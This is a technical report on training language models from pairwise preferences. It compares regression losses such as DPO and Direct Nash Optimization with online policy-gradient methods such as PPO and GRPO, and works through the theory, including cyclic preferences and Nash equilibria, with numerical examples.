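# Batched on-policy regression versus online reinforcement learning for training language models on preferences

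## Preference training and the choice of when to collect data

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after developers have trained it to predict text and usually fine-tuned it on example answers. It aims to improve the model's answers in ways that are hard to spell out in examples but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. The data therefore consists of comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which response is better. The process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even though the judge is now often another model. Developers came to favour comparisons over numerical scores because, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Workflow*, human raters struggle to give accurate absolute scores and find it easier to choose between two options.

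The model under training is called the policy. It is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The preference oracle is whatever judges the responses, which may be a person, a judge model, or a reward model (a model that has learned from earlier comparisons to give each response a score). Dong and colleagues treat the oracle's judgements as random. For a given prompt and pair of responses, each query picks the first response with some fixed probability, so two raters can disagree about the same pair without either being faulty.

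Any method built on these materials must specify a loss, the formula that turns judgements into a change in the model's weights, and how often the changed model writes new responses for the oracle to judge. These choices are easy to mistake for one because the best-known methods were introduced with both already fixed.

### The objective

Most of the theory starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

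$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that $y_1$ wins, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Responses with equal scores have an even chance of winning, while the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and 88% if it is 2. Developers fit a reward model by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. This is ordinary logistic regression on score gaps.

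The Bradley-Terry assumption gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some methods drop the assumption for that reason, including *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). For most purposes it is an adequate approximation.

Given a reward, the obvious next step is to make the policy produce high-scoring responses. Pushed without limit, this goes wrong. The reward model is only accurate on text resembling what it was trained on, and a policy that drifts far enough will find responses that score well and read badly. It may also collapse onto a handful of answers. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

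$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, and much of what follows depends on it:

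$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by the partition function $Z(x)$, the sum of those products, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and their rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the better response becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other (88% against 12%). With $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, and the worse response's probability is close to zero.

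The sum $Z(x)$ is easy to compute when there are only two possible responses, but a real model has far too many to sum over, so nobody can calculate the answer directly from the formula. Policy gradients and regression losses are two ways around this problem.

### Policy gradients

The average reward in the objective runs over the policy's own responses, and a response is a string of discrete tokens, so one cannot simply differentiate through the act of writing it. Policy-gradient methods replace that derivative with something that can be estimated from samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual form of the estimate:

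$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; \hat A_t \,\big]$$

The policy has weights $\theta$, and at step $t$ it takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ is how much better the outcome was than some baseline. The hat on $\mathbb{E}$ marks an average over a finite batch of samples. An update along $\hat g$ makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm of this kind.

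The estimate is valid at the policy that wrote the samples. After one update the weights have moved, and the same samples describe a model that no longer exists. It is tempting to keep using them anyway, since generating text is slow, but Schulman and colleagues call repeated steps on the same data "not well-justified" and report that they often produce destructively large updates. Their remedy, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), tracks the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ between an action's probability now and its probability when the batch was sampled, and maximises

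$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a token with a positive advantage more likely stops improving the objective once its probability is 20% higher than when the batch was collected. This lets PPO make several passes over each batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy. These experiments used tiny networks for simulated control, so they are weak evidence about language models, but they do show that reusing a batch requires some limit on how much the policy changes.

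PPO is also heavy to run. Its baseline comes from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward to come, and in preference training this sits in memory alongside the policy, the reward model and the reference policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, does without the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and sets the advantage of response $i$ to

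$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first two get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. The saving in memory comes at some expense in text: the *DeepSeekMath* runs sampled 64 responses to every question.

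### Regression losses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the exact solution and reads it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry only ever uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the optimal one, and what is left for each response is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. This is the implicit reward, the reward for which the current policy would already be optimal, up to a constant for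 each prompt. Using it in the logistic loss for reward models yields a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In the two-response example above, the policy that gives 88% and 12% has implicit rewards that differ by 1, which is the true gap. DPO is a regression method because it adjusts the policy until its implicit rewards predict the verdicts. Its loss is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classifiers.

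Each step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. A pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a margin of 3 gets a weight of about 0.05, and a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin gets about 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

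The DPO loss is averaged over compared pairs that the current policy need not have written, so the formula still applies when DPO makes many passes over old data or learns from another model's responses. However, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward, which a policy gradient estimates directly. DPO may also learn little from poor data. If the pairs contain nothing like the responses a better policy would write, fitting them provides no information about those responses.

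### When new responses come in

DPO originally trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, either sampled from the reference policy or taken from a public dataset. PPO and GRPO have always drawn new samples from the policy during training. It therefore became natural to speak of "offline DPO" and "online RL", as if the loss determined when data is collected.

Lanchantin and colleagues treat online and offline training as two ends of a range. Their system keeps two copies of the model, one being trained and one generating responses, and copies the trained weights to the generating copy every $s$ updates. This report calls $s$ the synchronisation interval. Training is online at $s = 1$, where every update uses responses from the latest weights, and offline at $s = \infty$, where the generating copy never changes. The team also ran DPO at $s = 5$, $10$ and $100$, and called these settings semi-online.

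Batched on-policy training collects data less often than online reinforcement learning. In each round, the current policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, the oracle compares them, and the policy then trains on the whole set, perhaps more than once. A round with 20,000 comparisons, batches of 64 and two passes over the data has a synchronisation interval of 625 updates. Rosset and colleagues, whose paper did much to spread the term, describe the set-up as a middle way between offline and what they call purely on-policy learning. Each round collects enough comparisons to form a dataset, and the policy can change a good deal before the next collection.

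They also concede in a footnote that the name is an "abuse of terminology". The method is not fully online, since data arrive only in batches. It is not strictly on-policy either, because some of the training responses come from other models, such as a stronger teacher. They say "offline" or "off-policy" might be more correct but would draw attention away from how much of the data, namely most of it, is sampled from the current policy. One could add that the label would be loose even without a teacher, because after the first update in each round the policy learns from responses written by a slightly older version of itself.

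*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, describes "iterated online RLHF" but warns that this is not the conventional sense of "online", since each iteration trains a new model. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls much the same arrangement "iterative RLHF" and explains that updates are infrequent because updating a language model takes substantial resources. Older work on reinforcement learning used the term "semi-batch". Because usage varies, a reader who meets "online" in this literature should check the interval between updates before drawing any conclusion from the word.

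Studies with the same interval $s$ can differ in three other ways. After each round, a developer may continue from the latest weights or restart from the original ones, may keep or discard the old comparisons, and may or may not update the reference policy to the current one.

### Loss and timing are separate choices

Both losses can run on either schedule, and published methods fill all four combinations.

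As used in *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO makes a single policy gradient update after each round of sampling. Online DPO uses a regression loss on the same schedule. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024) proposed a version in which a language model acts as judge. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current policy writes two responses at each iteration, the judge picks one, and the pair is used directly in the DPO loss. Dong and colleagues use the same loss in rounds, adding a large batch of newly judged pairs to the dataset each time. Periodic RLHF, described in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), also collects comparisons in rounds but uses a policy gradient method. It refits a reward model to everything collected so far, then improves the policy with a variant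 of REINFORCE.

| | New comparisons at every step | New comparisons in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy gradient** | GRPO with one update per sampled batch | Periodic RLHF |
| **Regression loss** | Online DPO | Iterative DPO |

Comparing GRPO with ordinary offline DPO changes both the loss and when the data is collected, so a win for GRPO could come from either. Separating the two effects requires comparisons that change only one of them at a time.

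The table doesn't show that responses and judgements can go stale at different rates when a learned reward model stands between the oracle and the policy. Periodic RLHF collects new oracle judgements only once per round, but within a round its policy gradient still samples fresh responses at every update and scores them with the frozen reward model. The offline baseline in the same paper also samples fresh responses this way, so only its labels are offline. In GRPO, the responses are always new, but the reward model scoring them may have been trained on comparisons of responses from a much earlier policy. *DeepSeekMath* also tests an iterative version that retrains the reward model on recent responses, mixed with 10% of older data, and resets the reference policy at the same time.

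### What "efficient" can mean

Papers on both approaches claim efficiency, but they often measure it differently. At least four quantities matter: labels from the oracle, responses generated by a model, computation used to update weights, and deployments, meaning the number of distinct policies used to collect data.

Deployments are the least familiar of these. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, proposed counting them because in medicine, robotics or dialogue, people may need to check every new policy before letting it act. An algorithm that deploys $I$ policies and collects $B$ samples with each uses $I \times B$ samples but only $I$ deployments. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for simulated robots, is sample-efficient but changes its policy after every sample, so it needs between half a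 million and a million deployments on common benchmarks. Matsushima and colleagues' method needed 5 to 10, though it used more samples than soft actor-critic. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, later made the number of deployments a formal complexity measure and gave lower bounds for it.

The recipes in Asghari and colleagues are a convenient example for language models because they all use the same 200,000 prompts in batches of 64, with one label per prompt. The offline recipe generates two responses per prompt for labelling and two more when it trains the policy. The periodic recipe does the same but collects data with a new policy every 400 batches, each time retraining both the reward model and the policy from their starting weights on all the data so far. The online recipe updates both models after every batch. It samples sixteen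 responses to each prompt, sends two of them for a label, and then samples sixteen responses to each of another 64 prompts to improve the policy further. Excluding evaluation, the totals are roughly as follows.

| Recipe | Labels | Responses generated | Reward-model updates | Policies deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 200,000 | 0.8 million | 3,125 | 1 |
| Periodic | 200,000 | 2.2 million | 14,325 | 8 |
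| Online | 200,000 | 6.4 million | 3,125 | 3,125 |

The periodic recipe requires the most reward-model training because it starts afresh each round and repeats the work of earlier rounds. Shortening its period from 400 batches to 40 would raise the number of updates above 126,000. This is what Asghari and colleagues mean when they say that shorter periods work better but become computationally onerous. A method that carried its weights over from round to round would avoid most of this extra computation.

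The online recipe avoids the retraining and improves the model more per label, but it requires more generated text per label and more deployments. The strongest variant in the paper, which also selects the pairs whose outcome the reward model predicts with the least certainty, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline recipe at 200,000. Assuming it samples as the plain online recipe does, 20,000 labels require about 640,000 responses, compared with the offline recipe's 800,000. It therefore uses about a tenth as many labels but only a fifth fewer responses, and it needs some 300 times as many deployments.

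Whether that is a good trade depends on the oracle. In these experiments it was a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was always available and answered immediately, so a deployment involved little more than copying weights. But according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), developers who collected human comparisons typically gave their crowdworkers a new model about once a week, and at that pace 313 deployments would take about six years.

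## Theory: turning a policy update into a regression problem

DPO fits the policy's implicit rewards to comparisons, assuming that every response has one fixed score. This assumption fails when preferences are cyclic. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), the batched on-policy method of Rosset and colleagues, also uses regression but doesn't assume a fixed score. It defines a response's reward as its chance of beating a response from the current policy, so the reward changes as the policy does.

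### A reward that moves with the policy

When no response is best, a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats. Consider a game in which two players each choose a policy, both policies respond to the same prompt, and the oracle picks a winner. $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the share of these contests that $\pi$ wins against $\pi'$. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Because the game is symmetric, it has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, and that policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. When three responses beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, this policy gives each a probability of one third.

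Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when no individual rater is confused. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three groups of people, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent: the first prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, maximising a Bradley-Terry reward produces a policy that always gives response 1, and a tiny shift in the population makes it always give response 2 instead. The Nash equilibrium policy gives each response about a third of the time and changes smoothly as the group sizes change.

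Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that finding the equilibrium takes only one policy, playing against itself. Their algorithm, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), repeats two steps. It first scores each response by its expected win rate against the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

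It then shifts probability towards the responses that scored well:

$$\pi^*_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\,\pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_t(x,y)/\eta\big)$$

This is again the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with the current policy as the reference policy and $\eta$ in place of $\beta$. Papers differ on whether $\eta$ multiplies or divides the reward. Here it divides the reward, so a larger $\eta$ means a smaller step.

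Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from $T$ updates approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their practical version of SPO scores each attempt by its share of wins against a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts and uses that score as the reward for PPO or soft actor-critic. They tested it on simulated control tasks and small games. In a game with three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while a baseline with a continually updated reward model usually settled on a single option. Language models would need more sampling, because the queue only works when every attempt addresses the same task, so the policy must write at least two responses to each prompt.

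Munos and colleagues had proposed a related algorithm, Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent), a month earlier. It charges both players a KL penalty, with weight $\tau$, for leaving the reference policy. It also changes the opponent. The current policy plays against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference policy,

$$\pi^\tau_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\tau/\eta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\tau/\eta},$$

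and the next policy starts from that mixture too. With these changes the latest policy converges, not just the average. After $T$ updates its KL divergence from the equilibrium of the penalised game is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. That is reassuring for an algorithm that takes thousands of small steps and much less so for one that takes a handful of large ones. With $\tau = 0.1$, the bound needs about 8,000 updates to promise a divergence of 0.1.

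The language-model version of Nash-MD uses a policy gradient and a learned preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one a person would choose. On a summarisation task judged by Google's PaLM 2, a policy trained against a mixture of itself and the reference policy, with weight 0.125 on the reference, beat a policy trained only against itself in 59% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues expect preference models to suit repeated rounds of data collection. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward can depend on which responses the raters compared, so a reward model from an earlier round may need replacing once the policy has changed. The probability that a person prefers one response to another does not depend on which responses were compared. In principle, a preference model can therefore be kept from round to round and trained on the added data, although with limited data it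 too will be least reliable on unfamiliar responses.

### Why the policy gradient is awkward here

To move the policy towards $\pi^*_{t+1}$, a PPO-style method minimises the KL divergence from $\pi$ to that target, which is the same as solving

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_t(x,y)\big] \;-\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\big]$$

Both terms average over responses from $\pi$, the policy under training, so every update calls for new samples.

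Deriving this objective also involves dropping a term, $\eta \log Z_t(x)$. The term is constant for each prompt, so dropping it leaves the best policy unchanged, but it does affect the noise. Suppose the possible responses to a prompt have win rates of 0.64, 0.42 and 0.27. Because win rates are never negative, a plain policy gradient raises the log-probability of whichever response it draws, even the worst, and it favors the first response only on average over many draws. Subtracting a baseline of about 0.5 gives the two weaker responses a negative weight from the first draw. PPO gets this baseline from a value model, which also has to learn from fresh samples.

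In SPO and Nash-MD, the reward also changes during training. The policy is optimized toward a target defined by its own win rates, the value model is fitted to the changing policy, and the win-rate estimates have to be updated as both change. Rosset and colleagues argue that running these processes at different speeds complicates tuning and can make training unstable, and that this has kept such methods from scaling.

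The argument about baselines is weaker than it looks because a usable baseline is known in advance. Whatever the preferences, a policy wins exactly half its contests with itself on every prompt. Munos and colleagues subtract 1/2 instead of training a value model, and GRPO doesn't train one either. The need for fresh samples and the moving reward are harder to avoid. How much trouble they cause is an empirical question, which the main DNO comparison doesn't answer because it includes no policy-gradient methods.

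### The derivation of DNO

DNO aims at the same $\pi^*_{t+1}$, which Rosset and colleagues call the soft policy iteration target, but reaches it by regression. The rearrangement behind DPO's implicit reward works here too:

$$r_t(x,y) = \eta \log \frac{\pi^*_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} + \eta \log Z_t(x)$$

So under the target policy, a response's win rate equals $\eta$ times the change in its log-probability from $\pi_t$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Replacing $\pi^*_{t+1}$ on the right-hand side with any other policy $\pi$ gives the implicit reward of $\pi$ relative to $\pi_t$. If the implicit rewards match the win rates, $\pi$ is the target policy.

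As in DPO, comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the constant. The gap between their implicit rewards is

$$\Delta_\pi(x,y_1,y_2) = \eta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

and training should bring it to $r_t(x,y_1) - r_t(x,y_2)$. DNO passes both gaps through the logistic function, which gives a prediction $\hat z = \sigma(\Delta_\pi)$ and a target $z = \sigma(r_t(x,y_1) - r_t(x,y_2))$, and then applies binary cross-entropy:

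$$\ell = -\,z \log \hat z \;-\; (1-z)\log(1-\hat z)$$

For a given $z$, this loss is lowest when $\hat z = z$. Apart from the reference policy, it differs from the DPO loss only in that $z$ is a soft target, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of a record of a single verdict.

The pair $(y_1, y_2)$ can come from anywhere: the current policy, an earlier one, or a stronger model acting as teacher. If the model is flexible enough to represent the target and the pairs cover the responses that matter, the loss has the same minimum in each case, and the choice of pairs affects only how much data it takes to find it. A policy gradient, by contrast, requires responses from the current policy, because its formula is an average over them. DNO still needs responses from $\pi_t$ to serve as opponents, because the win rates inside $z$ are win rates against $\pi_t$. But it doesn't have to generate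 them again after every update, because $\pi_t$ and the rewards stay fixed within a round.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the current policy assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.7 and response 3 with probability 0.9, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.6. No set of Bradley-Terry scores produces these preferences, since 0.7 and 0.6 would imply that response 1 beats response 3 with probability 0.78 rather than 0.9.

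The reward of response 1 is its win rate against a random draw from the policy, counting a meeting with itself as an even chance:

$$r_1 = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.64$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, the full update looks like this.

| Response | Current probability | Win-rate reward | $\exp(r/0.2)$ | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 24.5 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 8.2 | 0.16 |
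| 3 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 3.9 | 0.05 |

Each entry in the last column is the current probability times its exponential factor, divided by $Z_t = 15.5$, the sum of these products.

DNO reaches the target policy without computing the sum. For responses 1 and 2, the soft target is $\sigma(0.64 - 0.42) = 0.555$. At the start of the round, $\pi$ equals $\pi_t$, so every prediction is 0.5. At the target policy, the log-probability of response 1 has risen by 0.46 and that of response 2 has fallen by 0.64. Multiplying the difference between these changes, 1.10, by 0.2 gives 0.22, so the prediction is $\sigma(0.22) = 0.555$, which matches the soft target.

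The soft target is well below 0.7, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 head to head. DNO compares how well the two responses do against the policy's whole output, and these win rates often differ less than individual match-ups do. The small difference also makes the training signal weak. The cross-entropy on this pair starts at 0.693 and can fall only to 0.687.

### Why each round should improve the policy

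Define the value of moving from $\pi_t$ to some policy $\pi$ as

$$\ell_t(\pi) = P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\big]$$

The target $\pi^*_{t+1}$ is the policy that maximises this quantity, because it is the usual KL-penalised objective with the win rate as the reward. Staying put is also an option. A policy ties with itself and has zero divergence from itself, so $\ell_t(\pi_t) = 1/2$. The maximum cannot be lower than that, which gives

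$$P(\pi^*_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t)\big]$$

Any update that changes the policy therefore has a win rate above 0.5 against the old policy, by a margin the developer can compute. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.194, so the guaranteed win rate is 0.539. The actual win rate is $0.79 \times 0.64 + 0.16 \times 0.42 + 0.05 \times 0.27$, or about 0.587 when computed from unrounded values.

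The missing 0.048 is also a KL divergence. Averaging the expression for $r_t$ over the new policy, then over the old one, and subtracting shows that

$$P(\pi^*_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) = \tfrac12 + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi^*_{t+1})\big]$$

The second divergence is what the simple bound leaves out.

All of this concerns the exact target, whereas training produces an approximation, $\pi_{t+1}$. Rosset and colleagues bound the error. With $N$ comparisons in the round, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

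$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi_{t+1}, \pi^*_{t+1}\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{C_t\, R_{\max}^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right)$$

Here $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, and $R_{\max}$ limits how far any log-probability can move within a round. $C_t$ measures coverage and grows when the sampled pairs provide little information about the responses on which the learned policy and the target disagree. The proof assumes that the model can represent the target exactly and that training finds the policy with the lowest loss on the data.

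Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the win rate of a policy within total variation distance $d$ of the target is at most $d$ below the target's. In the example, any policy within 0.087 of the target still beats the old one. A round that ends further away may still improve the policy, but the theory does not guarantee it. Smaller steps leave less room for error, because a target close to the old policy has only a small advantage over it.

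Rosset and colleagues describe monotonic improvement as exclusive to batched on-policy updates. They reason that offline training has no later rounds in which to improve, and that a single gradient step, as in online training, may end far from the target. Their proof supports a narrower claim, because it depends only on the target and not on the regression loss. A policy gradient method that held $\pi_t$ and $r_t$ fixed for a whole round, while drawing fresh responses from the policy under training, would also maximise $\ell_t$, and would have the same guarantee if it got close enough to the target. The guarantee therefore comes from holding $\pi_t$ and $r_t$ fixed during each round, and regression is one way to use it. Online training also has a guarantee, since a sufficiently small step along the exact gradient of the win rate beats the policy it started from, though only slightly.

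### Improvement without convergence

With the preferences in the example, beating the previous policy at each update produces steady progress. Response 1 beats both others, so it always has the highest win rate, and repeated updates give it nearly all the probability.

The same guarantee is much less useful when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and start again from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with $\eta = 0.2$. After three exact updates, C has a probability of 0.87. After six, B has 0.98, because B beats a policy that mostly answers C. After nine, A has 0.96. Each policy beats the one before it by at least the guaranteed margin, yet the policy after six updates wins only 36% of its contests with the policy after one. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third, and the starting policy was closer to it than any of these later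 ones.

Swamy and colleagues saw this when they trained a simulated four-legged robot on a preference that made each final position lose to positions slightly further round a circle. As training went on, the robot's final position kept moving round the full circle. Its final positions covered the circle evenly when averaged over training, as the equilibrium should, but no single policy covered it evenly.

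This is why the convergence theorem behind SPO covers only the average of all the policies. DNO inherits the theorem, with added errors from each round. To use that average, a developer would have to keep every past model and pick one at random for each prompt. Rosset and colleagues concede that deploying this mixture is unrealistic and suggest keeping the policy that does best on validation data. That works well when preferences are mostly consistent, but when they are cyclic, the policy that looks best depends on the opponent chosen for validation.

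In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) ran several published algorithms on another game with three responses. Iterative DPO cycled between extreme policies, and methods that apply the SPO update without a penalty towards a fixed reference policy diverged, although their averages converge. A toy game cannot show how often language models encounter preference cycles strong enough to cause these failures.

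Rosset and colleagues also give a version of DNO for the penalised game. It replaces $\pi_t$ with the Nash-MD mixture, both as opponent and as starting point, and so aims to make the latest policy converge. The mixture is hard to sample from because a geometric mixture over whole responses requires a sum over all possible responses. In practice, one therefore mixes the two models' probabilities token by token, which is only an approximation.

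### From soft targets to large-margin pairs

The soft targets need accurate win rates, which take many comparisons to estimate. In the DNO experiments, the policy generated five responses to each prompt and GPT-4-Turbo supplied a sixth. Estimating a response's win rate from one yes-or-no comparison with each of the other five would give a standard error of about 0.2, nearly as large as the 0.22 gap between responses 1 and 2 in the example.

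The practical algorithm, DNO-Prct, gives up on the exact targets. It ranks the responses to each prompt, keeps only pairs with a clear winner, and sets $z = 1$. The second half of the cross-entropy then vanishes, leaving

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tilde\eta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_t(y^+ \mid x)} - \tilde\eta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_t(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other. This is the DPO loss with the latest policy as the reference, applied once per round to new data.

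Setting $z = 1$ needs justification because win rates differ by at most 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is only 0.73. Rosset and colleagues observe that multiplying both the rewards and $\eta$ by the same constant leaves the target policy unchanged, because only their ratio matters. With a constant of 10, the soft target for responses 1 and 2 rises from 0.555 to 0.90, and for responses 1 and 3 from 0.59 to 0.98. A label of 1 is then a fair approximation, especially for the pair with the wider gap. A larger constant would bring every pair closer to 1 but weaken the error bound, because large differences in reward hardly change the prediction on the flat part of the logistic curve. Discarding pairs with close rewards makes a moderate constant sufficient.

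The experiments fit this reasoning only loosely. They used a coefficient $\tilde\eta$ of 0.05 or 0.1. After undoing a scaling of 10, the larger value corresponds to $\eta = 0.01$. A win-rate gap of 0.22 would then multiply the odds between two responses by $e^{22}$, more than three billion, and no fine-tuning run moves that far in one round. A label of exactly 1 also has no finite optimum, since the loss keeps falling as the odds grow. In practice, the learning rate and the number of updates (at most one pass over each round's new pairs) limit the step, and neither appears in the guarantee.

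The judge was also less general than the theory. GPT-4-Turbo saw all six candidates at once and gave each a score out of six. In each training pair, the preferred response had to score at least 5 and the other at least two points lower, or one point lower if the preferred response came from the policy itself. Preferences based on these scores cannot form a cycle among the six candidates, so the model's good benchmark results are weak evidence of how DNO handles preferences that no single score can explain. The training set also departed from the theory by including some pairs from earlier rounds, to make the model less likely to repeat old faults.

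Rosset and colleagues conclude that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" could approach the Nash equilibrium of general preferences. There is something to this. Suppose both responses in every pair come from $\pi_t$, nobody filters the pairs, and the labels are the oracle's raw verdicts. At the start of the round, when $\pi = \pi_t$, the gradient of the loss works out as

$$-2\tilde\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_t}\big[\big(r_t(x,y) - \tfrac12\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

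A step that reduces the loss is therefore a policy-gradient step on the win rate, with 1/2 as the baseline. The two methods start each round in the same direction and differ only from the second update, when the policy gradient samples new responses and the regression reuses the old ones. As a result, this form of iterative DPO can stop changing only where all the policy's responses have equal win rates, as they do at an equilibrium. It may not reach such a point, as the cycle shows. Filtering the pairs or adding a teacher's responses breaks the equivalence between the two methods.

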